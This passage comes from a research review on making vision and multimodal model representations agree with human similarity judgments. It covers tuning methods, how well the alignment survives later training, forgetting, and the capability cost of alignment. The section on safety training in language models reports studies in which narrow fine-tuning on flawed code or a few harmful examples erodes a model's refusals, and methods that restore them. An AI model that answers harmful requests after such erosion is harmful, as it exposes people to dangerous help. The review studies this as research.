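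The likely cause is that the image encoder changed while the text encoder stayed frozen. The NIGHTS loss depends only on distances between images, so it doesn't change if all the image vectors rotate together. Suppose the cat picture and the caption "a cat" both start at (1, 0), and the fern picture and the caption "a fern" both start at (0, 1). A quarter turn of the image vectors moves the cat picture to (0, 1), the lizard to (−0.8, 0.6) and the fern to (−1, 0). The similarities among the three pictures are still 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so the loss is the same, but the cat picture now matches the caption "a fern" perfectly.

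This can happen without the image encoder losing visual information. A linear probe trained on the rotated vectors would separate cats from ferns as well as before. In the earlier probe tests, tuning CLIP on NIGHTS lowered its score on pet breeds by about two points, a small but real loss.

*Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information* (2023) provides more direct evidence for this mechanism. When CLIP continued training in successive phases, the image and text spaces rotated by different amounts, and the paper attributes most of the decline in retrieval to this mismatch. Both encoders could change in these experiments, whereas the text encoder was fixed in the NIGHTS comparison.

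Hu and colleagues did not check whether a rotation explains their result, and heavy tuning may have done other damage. They updated the full query, key and value matrices, which control how patches exchange information, in every layer of the image encoder. These matrices contain about 21 million weights in a network of this size, far more than the low-rank adaptation in the probe tests adjusted.

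Hu and colleagues conclude that human judgments improve benchmark scores most when they come first. But the comparison favored that order, because only the NIGHTS-first model trained on captions after the human judgments. A fairer version of late tuning would keep the caption loss on, or refit the text encoder at the end. LiT, which they cite, could do the refitting. It freezes a pretrained image encoder and trains only a text encoder to match it, and it reached 85.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

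Late tuning also has a practical advantage, since developers can apply it to existing models and try again with little compute if it fails. An early stage has to come before pretraining, which takes far more compute. Hu and colleagues propose testing how many triplets the method needs, from about 200 up to the full 20,000, but acknowledge that this would take considerable compute because every setting requires training another model.

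### Whether the human similarities survived

Hu and colleagues did not measure whether human-like structure lasted through training on 15 million captioned images, and the better benchmark results don't show that it did. The only NIGHTS score they report is 91%, for the model they tuned afterwards. They report none for the NIGHTS-first model after either training stage, and they did not test that model on THINGS or any other set of similarity judgments.

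Early training can have a benefit that lasts even after the network loses the skill it learned. The transformer first trained on brackets became a better image classifier, and the gain remained when Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned the network on other image datasets. This is evidence of path dependence, but it doesn't show whether the network could still match brackets. Similarly, the NIGHTS stage may have given the network weights that helped it learn from captions, and training on captions may then have replaced whatever it had learned about human similarity judgments.

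Researchers could easily test this with the existing models by scoring the NIGHTS-first model on held-out triplets after each epoch of the second stage and comparing it with the control. The control is essential because untuned models such as DINOv2 already agree with people on most NIGHTS triplets. If the two models scored the same by the end, the human structure would have disappeared even though the accuracy gain remained.

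### Human data during the main training

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *neural harmonizer*, the best-developed method for using human data throughout training. It uses maps of where people look for evidence in an image, not similarity judgments. The maps come from ClickMe, the online game described earlier, and cover nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs.

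For each photograph, the method computes how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, which gives a map g. It compares g with the human map φ and adds the mismatch to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so that both coarse and fine agreement count. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign then sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to the important regions. The last term penalizes large weights θ. Photographs without a human map contribute only to classification and the weight penalty, so only part of the training set needs human maps.

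Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, where 100% is the agreement between groups of people. The best of 84 ordinary networks reached 38%. The transformer's ImageNet accuracy also improved by about 4%. Two older convolutional networks made similar gains, while EfficientNet agreed much more with the human maps but was hardly more accurate.

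In another experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As more of the picture was visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way, although it had not been trained to do this. Linsley and colleagues add that harmonized networks better predict the responses of neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex and react to adversarial images more like people do.

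Human data can shape a network during its main training without lowering accuracy, at least for ImageNet classifiers. It is unknown whether this also makes the network's similarities more human-like. Fel and colleagues expected harmonization to improve predictions of perceptual similarity but left the test to later work. They did not try CLIP because of the cost of training it, and they thought a model of that scale might need more human maps.

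No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have mixed human similarity judgments into the main pretraining loss of a vision model. The closest work is Mehta and Bonner's coarse-label training, which shapes global structure from the first training step but uses no similarity judgments.

A NIGHTS term would be easy to add to CLIP's loss, and the caption loss would keep the two encoders matched, but the human data is limited. Over 32 epochs, a model trained on YFCC15M processes about 480 million image-text pairs. Adding one NIGHTS triplet per hundred pairs would mean repeating the whole NIGHTS dataset about 240 times, whereas garment retrieval in the earlier fine-tuning experiments peaked after little more than one pass. AligNet's ten million machine-labeled triplets would suit a run of that length better, since at the same rate training would use each triplet less than once on average.

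## What later training does to human-aligned structure

Every method described so far produces a network that agrees better with human similarity judgments when first tested, but developers often train the network further. They may update all its weights to read medical scans, answer questions about pictures or steer a robot arm. No published study appears to have trained AligNet, DreamSim or a similar model further and then measured its human alignment again. Mahner and colleagues, for example, scored their nine AligNet models without any further training. Conclusions about persistence must therefore draw on general knowledge of forgetting and experiments with other kinds of learned structure.

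### Measuring what remains

To measure persistence, a researcher needs a control, which is a copy of the same backbone that skips the human-alignment step but gets the same later training. Here is an invented example, in odd-one-out accuracy:

| | Before the intervention | After the intervention | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 48% | 60% | 54% |
| Control | 48% | 48% | 49% |

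The intervention added 12 points. After further training, the aligned model leads the control by 5 points, so 5 of the 12 points remain:

persistence = (54 − 49) / (60 − 48) = 0.42

Comparing 54% with the original 48% would overstate the intervention's effect as 6 points, because one of those points came from the later training, which raised both models' scores.

The difference is small here, but ordinary training alone can change human alignment a great deal. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) followed an open version of CLIP through 65 epochs of pretraining. The model's match with human ratings of distorted images peaked in the early epochs and then declined, while its accuracy on CIFAR-100 kept rising. If someone had tuned the model toward human ratings early on, the later decline would have looked like forgetting,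 even though it also happens without tuning.

Persistence can also fall because the control becomes more aligned. If the later task had coarse labels like those of Mehta and Bonner, which raise THINGS alignment by themselves, the control might also rise to 60%. Persistence would then be zero, even though the aligned model had lost none of its alignment.

Whether fine-tuning appears to change a model's human-likeness can also depend on the measure. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* compares the organization of a model's attention heads with that of human brain networks. Fine-tuning barely changed this score in any model family tested. The paper contrasts this score with RSA scores, which fine-tuning is known to shift.

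The benefits of human-like structure may outlast the structure or disappear before it does. Perceptual-Initialization improved later benchmark scores, but nobody checked whether the human similarities survived. The structure could also survive without improving scores when the later task has plenty of labels, since it helps most when labels are scarce. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave networks different training histories and then the same final training data. Their behavior converged, but their representations still differed according to their history. Task accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the similarities directly.

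### How later training moves old similarities

Later training changes weights to reduce the loss on the new task, and that loss does not include the old similarity judgments. Training can therefore change how the network represents a lizard even if the new task contains no lizards. Suppose a network's last layer is the transform diag(2, 1) from the earlier example, which doubles the animacy axis. The cosine of cat and lizard is then 0.83, and that of lizard and fern is 0.55. A developer then trains this layer only on plants that lie along the texture axis, as the fern does, and the weight on that axis grows from 1 to 3. The cosine of cat and lizard drops to 0.45, that of lizard and fern rises to 0.89, and the cat is again the odd one out.

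The arithmetic of a gradient step explains which images move. For an input x, one step changes a linear layer's matrix by

ΔW = −η δ xᵀ

where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The output for some other input v then moves by −η δ (x · v). An input at right angles to x does not move at all. In the example the cat stays put, while the lizard moves 0.8 times as far as the fern. Structure in directions that the new data never touches thus survives, at least in a single layer. In a deep network, changes to early layers alter the inputs of later ones, so few old images escape completely. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also shrinks weights that the new loss ignores.

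Further training can destroy a network's ability to recognize categories that are missing from the new data. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) took a network that finds drones in thermal video and trained it on a second collection of footage that contained no large targets. Its detection score on the original footage fell from 0.640 to 0.017 over 19 epochs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for large targets fell to zero, while the score for tiny ones hardly changed. Without large targets in the new data, no gradient corrected the damage to the weights that had detected them. An earlier training stage had lowered the network's score by only 0.033, so forgetting depends heavily on what the new data contains.

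How much damage an update does also depends on its direction. Near a minimum of the old loss, an update Δ to the weights raises that loss by approximately

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H, the Hessian, records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Take an invented case with two weights, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1. Changing the first by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, and changing the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.005.

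*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that the updates from a new task line up with the old task's high-curvature directions, even though nothing in the training is designed to make them do so. The paper links this alignment to forgetting both in theory and in experiments. Random updates, by contrast, should do little harm if most directions in a large network are nearly flat. Even a short and apparently unrelated round of training could therefore damage human alignment more than the size of the weight change suggests.

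### When a fitted transform goes stale

A post-hoc transform can stop working even if the backbone has lost nothing. Suppose further training happens to swap the two axes of the toy network, so that the cat is at (0, 1), the lizard at (0.8, 0.6) and the fern at (1, 0). All the similarities among them are the same as before. But the old transform, diag(2, 1), now stretches texture instead of animacy:

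| Transform applied after the swap | Cat and lizard | Lizard and fern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Old transform, diag(2, 1) | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Refitted transform, diag(1, 2) | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Once the axes swap, the old transform is worse than none, but refitting it restores the full gain. Refitting requires only the original human judgments and a little compute. Real backbones will seldom swap their axes this exactly, but any change in what their directions encode has a similar effect.

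The same problem complicates research on forgetting generally. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a model can perform worse without having lost knowledge. It cites work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that a language model seemed to have lost. A single score after further training therefore can't show whether information is gone or only harder to read out.

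A persistence test should therefore score the later model with no transform, with the old transform, and with one refitted to the new backbone. If only the old transform fails, the developer can fix the problem by refitting it. If the refitted one also fails, the backbone no longer encodes the human structure in a linearly readable form. Networks such as the AligNet students encode the structure in their own weights, so they have no separate transform to become outdated, although any classifier built on top of them still can.

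### Robot policies and multimodal models

The most detailed record of semantic structure during later training comes from robotics. A *vision-language-action model* starts as a network that handles images and text and is then fine-tuned on demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tracks one such model, π₀, through 30,000 steps of fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

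At seven points in the fine-tuning run, the researchers tested whether the vectors from which the model produces its actions could be matched to the right instruction. A separate, frozen text encoder supplied the instruction vectors, and small networks mapped both sets of vectors into a common space. The researchers trained these networks on eight tasks from each group and tested them on the other two. For the pretrained model, 62.74% of the matches were correct. This score dropped sharply early in fine-tuning, partly recovered, then declined again late in the run.

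Success on the familiar tasks rose almost throughout, while success on altered versions rose and then fell, much as the alignment score did. A developer who watched only the familiar tasks would have missed the decline. Across the six checkpoints with a trained policy, the rank correlation between success on the altered tasks and the alignment score was 0.943, which means the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighboring pair. But these are successive checkpoints of a single run, and overfitting could have lowered both scores without one causing the other.

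Xu and colleagues refitted the small mapping networks at every checkpoint, so an outdated mapping can't explain the decline. The result applies only partly to human alignment, because the score reflects how well actions match instructions, not which things people find similar, and the structure came from ordinary pretraining rather than human judgments. The experiment does show that later training can degrade useful structure while performance on the trained task improves.

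A model's performance on general visual tests can collapse after further training. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, fine-tuned two of Alibaba's multimodal models on robot data alone. One of them, Qwen3-VL, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so the drop is weak evidence about how far the underlying visual features had changed.

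Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six CLIP-style models and tested them repeatedly during training. In one test, the models had to match a photograph with a list of visual attributes, such as a bird's colors, without the name of the species. The researchers recorded each model's best score during training and its score at the checkpoint that named the target classes best, which is the one a developer would normally choose.

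On datasets with different classes from the training set, the attribute score peaked before the chosen checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases. In 54 of those, the score then fell by more than half a point, though the typical loss was only one to two points. In a related analysis of 78 runs, models whose weights moved further after the peak tended to lose more (rank correlation 0.61).

In one run that Onda and colleagues examined closely, images of the same class still grouped together at the end, but the match between images and text had weakened. If this holds more generally, similarities among images may persist better than an image encoder's fit with its text encoder. However, the experiment tested whether classes remained distinct, but not whether the similarities between classes persisted, such as lizards being closer to cats than to ferns.

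Some later training may improve the encoder. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) trained image encoders inside multimodal chat models, either by imitating sample answers or by learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The second method brought the encoders' similarities closer to those of language models than the first did, and pairing the encoder with a larger language model also brought them closer. The study measured agreement with language models rather than with people, but it shows that the effect on an encoder depends on the later objective as well as the amount of training.

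### Safety training in language models

Language-model developers face a related problem with refusals. They train a model to decline harmful requests, but a customer who then fine-tunes it for some narrow purpose can undo that training. Refusals concern behavior rather than similarity judgments, but both are added late to a pretrained network.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further tuning on code with security flaws. The instruction-tuned model gave a harmful sample answer a low probability, while the version tuned on flawed code gave it about the same probability as the base model. Giordani concludes that the narrow tuning eroded the earlier safety training and let the base model's tendencies return.

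He also compared the gradients from flawed code with those from the same code under a prompt that explained its educational purpose. The two sets often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which he takes as a sign that the narrow tuning reverses alignment. However, he first subtracted the average gradient across both sets, which by itself makes two distinct groups look opposed. The result is therefore better evidence that the gradients differ than that they conflict.

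Unrelated training is often less harmful than this suggests. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tuned five language models on five ordinary tasks, such as writing database queries and summarizing chats. They stress that even clean data can make a model answer more harmful questions. In the worst case, Mistral 7B, the share answered rose from 11.7% to 21.3%. Gemma 2B answered 4.6% before tuning and at most 4.5% after, and neither of two Llama 2 models exceeded 1.3%.

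Conflicting data did far more damage. When Yang and colleagues added 100 harmful questions, with answers, to about 78,000 database examples, Gemma answered 51.1% of harmful test questions. By analogy, a later task that contradicts human similarity judgments may threaten human-aligned structure more than a much longer but unrelated task. Sorting photographs by texture regardless of the object would be such a task, since it rewards placing the lizard near the fern.

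Some kinds of later training cause little forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot policies that learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning kept most of their earlier skills. The paper attributes this partly to training that keeps the policy's behavior close to the original model's. However, forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of three ingredients.

### Freezing the encoder

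Developers can preserve all of an encoder's human alignment by freezing it during later training. A transform fitted to the encoder also stays valid. However, the layers above may still learn not to use the human-aligned structure, and the encoder can't adapt to new kinds of images.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, measured this trade-off in a robot model with two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. They report the share of simulated tasks that the robot completed:

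| What stayed fixed during robot training | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| Language layers | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Freezing vision helped, but freezing the language layers left the model almost unable to act. Freezing one vision encoder worked better than freezing both, which suggests the task needs some visual adaptation. On LIBERO, every version completed less than 5% of tasks under new conditions, so the advantage of freezing may not be general. Huang and colleagues measured task success rather than similarity, but if robot developers can freeze vision without losing performance, they can keep a human-aligned encoder intact.

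Another option is to freeze one copy of the model and train a second. In TwinBrainVLA, the trainable copy can draw on the frozen copy's internal states at every layer. With a 3-billion-parameter backbone, this raised the average success rate on robot tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. A single 7-billion-parameter backbone reached only 44.8%, so extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. The drawback is having to run two models instead of one.

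Developers can also restrict how much of the network changes. *Don't Judge Before You CLIP* (2025) adapted CLIP to perceptual tasks and got the worst results from updating the whole image encoder, better ones from freezing it and the best from LoRA. *Wake up for Touch! Mask-isolated Tactile Alignment Learning in MLLMs* (2026) trained a small multimodal model on touch data and varied what appears to be the share of weights that training could change. At 100%, the model's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, fell from 40.9 to 1.3. At 30%, it scored 42.6 and learned touch almost as well as at 100%.

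### Penalizing distance and merging weights

A developer can penalize the weights' distance from a starting point instead of freezing them, as AligNet's training does with the original backbone. To protect human alignment during later training, the penalty would have to measure distance from the weights after alignment, θ_A.

*MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when this penalty is a good substitute for the old training data. If the old loss curves equally in every direction, the curvature formula above reduces to a constant times the squared distance. That assumption is the penalty's weakness. In the two-weight example, the penalty is the same for both changes of 0.1, although one does a hundred times as much damage, and real updates tend to go in the damaging directions.

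Several methods do not make that assumption. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) estimates which directions matter most for a language model's alignment and penalizes weight changes along them more heavily. It reduced forgetting by up to 50%, measured by the loss on held-out pretraining text. MAPS keeps early vision layers close to their starting weights and lets later language layers change more. In the simulated tasks above, limiting all layers equally had raised success under new conditions only from 8.9% to 13.6%. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead fine-tunes with a method that favors weights for which the loss stays low after small changes.

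For human alignment, the curvature would be computed from the loss on human triplets, which takes little data. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Merging happens after the later training. In its simplest form, a developer averages the aligned weights with the fine-tuned ones, θ_F:

θ = (1 − α) θ_A + α θ_F

Onda and colleagues used this kind of average, with the pretrained weights in place of θ_A. The averaged model recovered part of the lost attribute matching and still performed well on the target classes. But averaging fails if the two sets of weights are too far apart, because the weights in between may perform worse than either.

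Wang and colleagues tested several merging methods on CoOp, which adapts CLIP by learning a prompt. Accuracy on classes absent from CoOp's training had dropped from CLIP's 74.2% to 63.2%. MERGETUNE trains the adapted model a little further so that paths of low loss connect it to both CLIP and the original CoOp model. This brought accuracy on those classes back to 74.0%, while accuracy on the trained classes fell from 82.7% to 80.8%. TIES and DARE, two standard merging formulas that involve no further training, lowered the combined score. Merging can restore lost ability, but the evidence concerns class names and attributes, and CoOp leaves the image encoder unchanged.

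In a more selective repair, Yang and colleagues used 256 harmful prompts to find the weights most responsible for lost refusals, then restored only those weights to their original values. Across 125 fine-tuned language models, the share of harmful questions answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.93%. The same method could be applied to a vision model by replacing the prompts with a set of human triplets, provided the developer had kept the aligned weights.

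### Keeping human data in the mix, or realigning at the end

Human judgments can also stay in the loss during later training, so that their gradient counters any drift. Xu and colleagues did something similar for their robot model by adding a loss term that pulls the action vectors toward a frozen text encoder's vectors for the instructions. A separate channel carries details that the robot needs but the instruction omits, such as timing. On a real two-armed robot, average success rose from 51.3% to 70.0% on familiar tasks and from 49.5% to 71.0% under changed conditions, with 20 trials per task.

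Part of the gain probably came from new information supplied by the reference encoder rather than from preservation. In simulation, a version without that encoder, which only grouped vectors from the same task, also improved success, but much less.

Mixing in old data doesn't always preserve earlier skills. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on equal parts robot data and general questions about images, its general visual skill still declined steeply. Those questions influence the encoder only through the model's answers, whereas a triplet loss acts directly on the similarities between representations. Mixing in human similarity judgments might therefore limit drift better, though this is inferred from the mechanism and no experiment supports it. The judgments would also be easy to supply, since AligNet's method needs relatively few machine-labeled triplets.

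Realigning a model at the end avoids the question of persistence, because no training follows, but it could damage what the model has just learned. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) gives an idea of how large that damage might be. It took models that predict brain responses to pictures and tuned them toward human similarity judgments. Alignment rose by 190% on average for models tuned to one person and by 119% for models tuned to a population, while accuracy in predicting brain activity fell by 9.2% and 7.1%, respectively. The paper calls these losses modest compared with the gains, but percentage changes in two different scores are not directly comparable, and a low starting score makes a gain look large.

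Such losses do not always occur. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) found that speech models tuned on brain recordings never did worse than the pretrained model on the downstream tasks tested, whatever the amount of tuning data.

Realigning at the end of training also changes the model's vectors, so anything the developer has already built on them, such as classifiers and text encoders, may need refitting. The late tuning of CLIP on NIGHTS did not include this step.

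## Whether the cost is affordable in frontier training

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer would add human similarity judgments to the training only if the result were worth the capability cost, or alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for language models trained to be safe:

tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

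Here Φ is the model's score on a set of general benchmarks, and the two θs are its weights before and after the alignment step.

The formula covers only lost accuracy. A developer also pays for compute and human data, and may have to accept constraints on later training, such as a frozen vision encoder. Lost accuracy can easily be the largest of these costs. Suppose doubling the training compute raises a benchmark score by 2 points, and an alignment step uses 0.1% of the compute but lowers the score by 1 point. Recovering that point would take √2 times the training compute, or about 41% more.

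### The tax on language-model assistants

The term became common through early work on assistants, where "alignment" means helpful and harmless conduct rather than human-like representations. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested a very light intervention. They put 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before every request. On two sets of programming problems, this made small models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changes to the test's formatting affected scores much more.

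In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on answers that people had written and ranked. Its scores fell on reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and French-to-English translation. Mixing in more of the original pretraining objective removed most of the loss, but not all of it. The final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The paper warns that developers might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning a large loss of capability, which would leave capable systems unaligned.

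Recent measurements of capability loss vary widely with the training data. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests lowered its average reasoning accuracy by 7.09 points with one safety dataset and by 30.91 with another, which consisted of direct refusals. The second dataset also made the model safer than the first did, so part of the difference reflects a trade-off between safety and reasoning.

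Some of the capability loss brings no gain in alignment, however. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs of better and worse answers by how strongly the untuned model already favored one of them, and trained separately on each group. Training on the group with the weakest initial preferences lowered general capability by 0.08 points, while training on a group with stronger ones lowered it by 0.84. Both improved agreement with human preferences by 3.33 points.

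Benchmark averages can also miss harmful side effects. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training makes models' confidence less accurate and their answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss of variety by asking models each question ten times. For Qwen3-14B, all ten answers meant the same thing on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its base version. The figure was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral 7B, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

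The most direct attempt to remove the tax is a correction to the gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compute one gradient for the safety loss, g_s, and another for the reasoning loss, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

g̃_s = g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

The correction subtracts the part of the safety update that would raise the reasoning loss. If the safety gradient g_s is (1, −1) and the reasoning gradient g_r is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (1, 0). Sun and colleagues report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

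The guarantee holds only for small steps and for abilities that the reasoning data covers. The method also trains on that data, which could hide some of the decline in ability. If a model gained 3 points from the extra reasoning practice and lost 2 to safety training, its score would still rise by 1. In principle, a loss on human triplets could replace the safety loss, and the correction would then protect general abilities while the model's similarities change.

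### Correlation and intervention

Muttenthaler and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that better object-recognition models often match human judgments less well. This comparison can't show that making a model more human-like would lower its accuracy, because the models differ in other ways too.

Suppose a training technique raises accuracy and, as a side effect, lowers agreement with people. Strong data augmentation might be one, since developers use it to improve accuracy and it lowered agreement with human ratings of damaged images. In this invented example, z is how heavily a developer uses the technique, h is agreement with people, and

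accuracy = 70 + 10z + 0.2(h − 50)

| z | Agreement with people (h) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 45% | 79% |
| 2 | 40% | 88% |

Across the three models, accuracy and agreement are perfectly negatively correlated, even though higher agreement raises accuracy in the formula. If the third model's agreement rose from 40% to 50% and nothing else changed, its accuracy would rise to 90%.

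The true effect could just as well be negative, and researchers can only find out by intervening. In vision models, the gLocal transform slightly improved few-shot classification with CLIP, while NIGHTS tuning by Sundaram and colleagues lowered accuracy on most natural-image datasets. Both made the backbones more human-like by some measure, so the effect on accuracy depends on which human judgments researchers add and how.

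### The U-shaped relation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) offer a reason to expect both signs in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat or to the fern?" The student interprets each answer using its own representation, which disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions. Each answer then carries only

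C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With 10% disagreement it needs 1.9 times as many answers as with none, and with 30% it needs 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers are worthless. At 90% the student again needs only 1.9 times as many, because it can reverse every answer and be right most of the time. Learning should therefore be easiest for students that agree with the teacher very often or very rarely.

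They tested the prediction on 491 networks trained on ImageNet, using the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. The networks had to learn the classes of CIFAR-100 from 1 to 80 examples each. Few-shot accuracy did follow a U shape, and alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy. Robustness showed a similar pattern. These are average accuracies on ImageNet-A, the set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong:

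| Measure of alignment | Five most aligned models | Five closest to average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Spearman correlation | 46.8% | 12.3% | 21.8% |
| Triplet agreement | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% |

If the curve describes cause and effect, the capability loss depends on how aligned a model is at the start and how much the developer increases its alignment. A poorly aligned model would get worse at first and improve only after passing the middle of the alignment range. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore warn that a developer with too little human data to reach high alignment might do better not to align the model at all.

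The theory does not explain the left side of the curve well. It puts the low point at 50% disagreement, the rate expected from guessing, so models to the left would have to disagree with people more often than chance. Few networks seem to do so. Even the least aligned classifier in the AligNet study scored slightly above guessing on coarse triplets. In the experiment, "medium" means close to the average of the 491 models, which is not necessarily 50% disagreement.

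The poorly aligned models that learn well may therefore do so for reasons unrelated to alignment. All the BEiT models combined very low alignment with high few-shot accuracy, which suggests that something in how that family was built or trained was responsible. The U shape is also a correlation across models, though the researchers corrected for ImageNet accuracy. AligNet doesn't settle the question, because it took its classifiers from very low alignment to very high in one procedure, and the published results don't show how accuracy changed at the levels in between.

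### A test on multimodal chat models

The intervention closest to frontier systems is in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026). E, Du and colleagues tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on 80,000 odd-one-out choices from THINGS.

The researchers also trained the models to explain their choices. For each triplet, they removed one at a time the 66 dimensions that Hebart and colleagues had found in the human data. They treated the dimension whose removal most changed the predicted choice, such as "metallic", as the main reason for the choice. Another language model wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and Qwen3-VL learned to produce the explanation and then the answer. To limit forgetting, the researchers added about 228,000 ordinary examples to the training data, such as image captions and questions about several pictures.

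The table compares each tuned model with its original version, which was prompted to reason step by step on the odd-one-out task. MMBench is a broad test of visual understanding.

| Parameters | Agreement with people on THINGS | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 53.4% → 56.8% | 48.4% → 51.6% | 83.0% → 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.3% → 57.0% | 50.7% → 54.2% | 83.9% → 83.9% |
| 30 billion | 55.4% → 56.2% | 53.2% → 57.6% | 87.4% → 83.9% |

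For the largest model, agreement with people rose by 0.8 points, while its MMBench score fell by 3.6 points and its MMMU score rose by 4.3. E and colleagues call the MMBench drop a slight alignment tax, but it doesn't look slight for this model. Whether the model got better or worse overall depends on which benchmark a developer cares about.

It is also unclear how much of either change came from the human judgments. The main results compare the tuned models with the originals, not with models tuned on the 228,000 ordinary examples alone. Those examples could have raised the MMMU score, lowered the MMBench score, or both.

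The researchers also found that the tuned models' internal states better matched brain activity in four people. This suggests that tuning changed more than the written answers. However, they set all negative changes to nearly zero before mapping the results onto the brain, because they considered those changes tiny. The maps therefore can't show where the match got worse.

### Whether scale will supply it anyway

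The intervention is worth using in frontier training only if scale alone does not make representations human-like, the intervention takes few resources, the gain in similarity survives later training, and general performance does not fall.

The evidence from vision backbones mostly supports the claim about scale, but current models still often disagree with people. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text or images into vectors for search, against people's comparative judgments. The best text model agreed with people on fewer than 70% of comparisons, and most multimodal models agreed on fewer than 57%.

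E and colleagues supply the best objection. Their tuned models all ended up between 56% and 57%, and the largest untuned model came within a point of that with step-by-step reasoning alone. They argue that bigger models learn more human-like concepts during pretraining, which leaves less for tuning to add. A frontier model is presumably far larger, so it might gain nothing from tuning.

Their own figures only partly support this. When the original models had to answer immediately, agreement fell as model size increased, from 41.5% to 40.5% to 37.1%. With reasoning, the largest model was still 13 points below the noise ceiling. Larger models may be getting better at working out what people would say without representing the objects in a more human-like way. That would be enough for a developer who needs only the answers, but not for one who uses the vectors directly for image search or robot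 control.

### Whether it is cheap to add

The direct compute and data requirements look small. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), tuning a model with AligNet takes several orders of magnitude less compute than training it from scratch. The human data is reusable, and the Qwen3-VL results used 80,000 human choices, about 2% of the THINGS choices available for training.

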